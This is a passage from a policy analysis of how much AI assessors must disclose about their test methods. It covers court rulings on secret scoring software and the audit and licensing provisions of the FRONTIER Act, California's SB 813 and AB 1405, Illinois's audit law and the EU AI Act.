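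The court said that if a public agency bases important decisions on a secret formula that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the agency from doing so and leave the trade secret alone. It didn't order SAS to publish its code. The district settled that October and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them.

The case also showed why errors in relative scores can be hard to correct. The district had told teachers that it couldn't easily fix one person's score because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and everyone else's score might change. AILuminate's grades have a similar weakness because MLCommons grades each chatbot by comparison with a reference system. If a developer showed that the grader had misjudged the reference system's answers, MLCommons might have to regrade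 every chatbot. An assessor that uses relative scores should say beforehand who pays for a recalculation and what happens to grades that other developers have already advertised.

### State v. Pickett

Police in New Jersey found DNA from several people on a gun, and prosecutors wanted to use it against Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder. They relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let them inspect it under strict terms, which they rejected. The company argued that published validation studies had shown that the program worked.

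In 2021, a New Jersey appeal court sided with Pickett and granted the defence's experts access to the source code and to documents about how the company had developed and tested it. The experts would see this material before the trial judge decided whether the jury could hear the result. A protective order would restrict what they could do with the material and keep it from the public.

The court didn't accept that validation studies were enough, partly because people connected with the program had helped write many of them. It also noted that independent code reviews of two rival programs had found faults. A validation study tests a program on a sample of cases, so it can miss a fault that affects only unusual ones but that an expert might find by reading the code.

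Even with access to TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code, an expert reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half working years to review them. A developer that won the right to inspect an AI grader would have a harder task, because nobody can find a mistake by reading a neural network's weights. The developer would learn more by running the grader on answers that experts had already marked.

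Of the three challenges, only Pickett's gave the defence access to the code. In Loomis's case the judge received a warning, and the Houston court was prepared to stop the district from using the score but not to make SAS reveal the formula. All three challenges were against a government, and due process doesn't apply to a private index that gives a company a D. A developer would have a better argument if officials used a secret score to block its model. The Houston ruling suggests that a court might then stop the officials from relying on the score but let the assessor keep its test secret.

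### What the new AI rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public learns about the method | What officials learn | Whose trade secrets it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors | Bill before Congress | A description in each report, with redactions | The full plan, and unredacted reports and records on request | Doesn't say |
| California's SB 813 | Law, with designation rules due by January 2028 | Nothing guaranteed | Methods in the application, then yearly summaries | The assessor's |
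| California's AB 1405 | Law, with a registry due by January 2029 | The standards used and the basis for accuracy claims, with redactions | The same, plus whatever an investigation obtains | The assessor's |
| Illinois's audit law | Law, with audits from January 2028 | The methodology in the audit report, with redactions | A redacted report | The developer's |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models, but the code is voluntary | Summaries in some cases | Outside evaluators' reports and samples from tests | Anyone's |

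None of these rules requires an assessor to publish its whole method. They also do not cover most of the assessors discussed so far, because an organisation that publishes a benchmark or a company rating without a legal mandate can generally choose how much to disclose. The White House's voluntary vetting framework is less transparent than any of them, because the government has withheld even its criteria.

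### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill has five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress hasn't passed it.

The bill would make the largest developers hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). These are developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would report at least every six months.

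An IVO's method would reach officials in three ways:

1. To get a licence, an applicant files a plan with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It covers the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant intends to use, and how it will keep them up to date.
2. Each report describes the IVO's methods, the materials it reviewed and any limits on its access. It goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
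3. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can ask for the unredacted report and the records behind it, which the IVO and developer must keep for at least five years.

The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, though the bill doesn't require any such rechecks. This may be one of the bill's most useful clauses, because rechecks were part of the system that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

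The licence would involve the government in the substance of the method, which US law forbids for credit ratings. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No assessor can currently prove this about its tests. The Under Secretary would therefore have to refuse every applicant or accept much weaker evidence than the wording suggests.

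"Acceptable" also depends on a value judgement. The bill treats mitigation as acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO values the benefits at $100 billion and thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $200 billion and the model fails. Anyone disputing the verdict would need to see those estimates, but the bill requires only a description of the methods and a detailed assessment.

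The public would see less than officials. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and explain the redactions. If the explanation looks weak, the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review, but a customer, rival or journalist could not. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule.

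They also couldn't get the file through the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts reports and supporting materials. The exemption doesn't clearly cover the plan an IVO files for its licence, but the bill doesn't require officials to publish that plan, and the Act already exempts trade secrets.

### Whose trade secrets?

Most of the FRONTIER Act's protections for trade secrets were apparently written for developers. A separate part of the bill requires a somewhat larger group of developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. When such a developer publishes the audit report, it may redact details of its own trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms and cybersecurity, but that part of the bill doesn't mention the auditor's trade secrets.

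For licensed IVOs, the bill allows redactions to protect "trade secrets" but doesn't specify whose. An IVO could argue that its rubric and jailbreaks qualify. But the developer publishes the report, and the bill doesn't give the IVO the right to mark passages for redaction before publication. A developer that received a bad result might see little reason to protect the IVO's method.

An IVO could protect itself by putting its test items in a confidential annex, which the public version may omit. It could also ask for a contract that limits what the developer publishes or, if the items are dangerous, rely on the clause that allows redactions for public safety. The easiest protection would be to describe its methods too vaguely to reveal anything. The bill discourages this by requiring a senior member of the IVO to certify that the report omits nothing material, but it doesn't specify how detailed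 a method description has to be.

The bill is also inconsistent about how much of the yearly compliance audits officials would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted. Congress would need to fix this, because a regulator that sees only the redacted version can't judge whether the redactions are justified.

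None of the redactions would expire. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter called for time-limited redactions, and many secrets lose their value over time, for example when a jailbreak stops working or the assessor retires a test item. Requiring the developer to republish the report after two years, with only the redactions it still needed, would take little work and let outsiders check old verdicts.

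### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes on SB 813 of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. SB 813 takes effect on January 1 and is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for designating IVOs. An applicant must submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methodologies. After its first year, it must also send the agency and the Legislature an annual report with summaries of its methods and any changes in its funding or application.

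An independent verification organization (IVO) may redact trade secrets from its annual report, even in the copy it sends the agency. It has to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law doesn't expressly let the agency demand that version. The redaction clause doesn't cover the IVO's original application, so the agency may know more about an IVO's first method than about later changes to it. The agency must publish its criteria for designating IVOs, but it doesn't have to publish the IVOs' methods.

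AB 1405 instead covers audits of whether a company has the internal controls and processes it needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit in California without registering. Registered auditors must file a standard operating procedure that lists the standards they apply and describes the basis for any claims about their accuracy, reliability or validity. The state will publish the procedure, but the auditor may redact its trade secrets.

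An earlier version of the bill would have required auditors to disclose more to the public. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves the text as of March 2026. Under that text, auditors would have had to describe their protocols in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they followed recognised industry standards, and to supply documents supporting their claims of accuracy. It had no exception for trade secrets. The final law requires references to standards instead of the detailed protocol, and a description instead of the documents. An auditor can now name an ISO standard, say that it validated its procedure internally, and redact most of the rest.

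The audited company gets much more. The auditor's report must include the results and any documentation needed to show their basis, and the auditor must keep that documentation for ten years. The company should therefore be able to contest a finding about its own controls. But if the audit included a secret test, the same clause might force the auditor to hand over test items, and the law doesn't specify how to resolve that conflict.

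Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. The agency may then investigate, refer the auditor to the Attorney General or remove it from the registry. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A customer can therefore complain, but only about the auditor's conduct, and a customer who has seen only a redacted procedure would struggle to show that a particular result was wrong.

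Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and their firms meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. Accountancy firms also sell assurance, so this exemption gives them an advantage over smaller AI specialists, and accounting standards don't establish whether a chatbot test is any good. Supporters can argue that these standards are older and stricter than any that AI auditors have.

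### Illinois

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to pass a transparency and safety law for large AI developers, and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026.

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the state's audit requirements. The firm advises companies on such rules. From January 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the audit report must state the methodology and the kind of information reviewed. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report,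 and sends the redacted copy to the state.

To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises or stop the auditor from copying documents and taking notes. If someone later disputes the audit, an auditor that couldn't take records away may have little to show a reviewer beyond its own report.

Test items matter less in a compliance audit than in a safety test. An auditor doesn't need a secret questionnaire to establish whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours. Judging whether the company's safeguards work is harder. A developer could pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak safety framework, and could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate the same way.

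Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A customer or rival who thinks an audit is wrong can tell the Attorney General but can't sue under the law.

### The EU AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

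The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless an exception applies, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. They also supply at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks.

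Those samples bring regulators closer to the actual test than a description of the methodology would. Five are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to judge its quality, because if a tenth of the items are flawed, five random ones will include no flawed items about 59% of the time. The public gets less, since signatories publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

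The EU AI Act protects the confidential information of any person or company, which should include an assessor. It also sets out more clearly than the American rules how some parties can object. A developer has a right to be heard before the Commission acts against it. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. An appeal procedure must be available for products that need approval from a notified body. None of these rights guarantees that the person objecting will see the assessor's test items or marks.

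### Suing over a missed danger

An injured person has the strongest reason to see an assessor's records but the fewest ways to get them. In most lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Elisabeth Schmitt's case against TÜV Rheinland was about whether its inspectors should have looked at invoices. Someone harmed by an AI system might similarly want to know which tests the assessor skipped.

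Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by borrowing from the US law that shields makers of emergency medical products. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

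The claimant also couldn't demand documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. This would be a serious obstacle, because the evidence of misconduct would probably be in those documents. Even a court willing to order disclosure on the terms in Pickett's case might dismiss the claim first.

There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Few assessors could pay for that or insure against it, so careful firms might refuse the work. The Under Secretary would still have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable risk levels, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

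But revoking a licence doesn't compensate anyone, and the official deciding whether to revoke it would be judging a method that the same office had approved. Congress could cap an assessor's liability instead of removing nearly all of it. It could also let courts order confidential disclosure of the method after a catastrophe, even if the assessor owed no damages.

Under California's SB 813, by contrast, an audit performed under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer could point to a good assessment in its defence. The injured person would then have a strong argument for seeing how the assessor reached the score, since a court can hardly weigh a score without knowing what it measured.

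### Should the government license assessors?

Supporters of licensing argue that most buyers can't judge an assessor's method, so a competent official should do it for them. An assessor can show its items to a regulator without publishing them, and a regulator that can revoke a licence has more influence than a reader who can only complain. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the California bills, favoured what it described as a flexible, market-based system in which the state sets the outcomes and accredited experts check whether AI systems achieve them.

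In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, face consequences for misconduct and keep companies' trade secrets confidential. They also wanted clear standards by which companies, the public and courts could evaluate audit reports.

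The last demand is hard to reconcile with a secret method, because nobody can evaluate a report against a standard if the relevant part of the method is missing, and the final version of AB 1405 lets auditors leave much of it out. The shortage of auditors is a better objection. Latham & Watkins expect Illinois's requirements to sharply limit the choice of auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience of formal audits. The states' delays until 2028 and 2029 partly address this by giving firms time to hire and train people.

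The Chamber of Commerce also objected to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member state commission to set safety standards. It said that no seven people could understand every industry that uses AI, and that the commission might in effect make rules without the usual public procedures. Lawmakers dropped the commission, and the final law instead has the existing agency consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

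This answers the complaint about expertise, but it gives engineers from the companies that assessors will test a say in the criteria for choosing those assessors. The engineers know a great deal about what makes a test good, and they benefit if the criteria favour lenient assessors. Publishing each group's advice would help outsiders notice if that happened, but the law requires only a report to the Legislature on the groups' findings.

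Encode, a safety advocacy group, wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the proposed commissioners so that no branch of government had too much influence. The bill's author agreed, but the change became irrelevant when the commission was dropped from the bill. The agency now in charge answers to the governor, so Encode's concern applies at least as much to the law that passed.

Licensing also risks giving a weak method official approval. California's agency has to state that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system or model, and AB 1405 requires a similar notice about registered auditors. Buyers may ignore these notices. A licence under the FRONTIER Act would be a stronger endorsement, since the Under Secretary has to approve the plan. That is a good reason to publish at least each approved plan's risk definition, aggregation rule and thresholds, so that outsiders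 could dispute the judgement without seeing any test items.

Anthropic has taken more than one position on licensing. In June 2026, it proposed that governments explore licensing evaluators and arrange pooled or public funding for them. The evaluators would publish reviews of each developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate, and could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential. The proposal, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, specifies what a developer must show the evaluator but not what the evaluator must disclose about its own tests.

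In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrode state laws. Dropping the licence would make it easier for new assessors to enter the market. But the FRONTIER Act uses licensing to make assessors show their methods to an official, so a bill without licences would need a separate disclosure requirement.

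### Federal law and the states

Companies that work in several states object to following different rules in each. Illinois has tried to reduce the problem by letting developers comply instead with any federal rule the state designates as equivalent. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Newsom has also called for national regulation.

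The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for auditing, independent verification and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor, lists Illinois's law among those it would override. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 might not be overridden, because they regulate assessors and don't themselves require any developer to hire one, but the summary doesn't mention them.

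If Congress passed the bill unchanged, federal officials would learn more about assessors' methods than any state now requires them to disclose, and the public would probably see about as much as it will under the Illinois law. If the government suspended a model, the developer would get a court review and a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The bill doesn't provide an appeal against the IVO's assessment itself, so if that assessment led to the suspension, the developer might have no right to contest the score until the government had acted.
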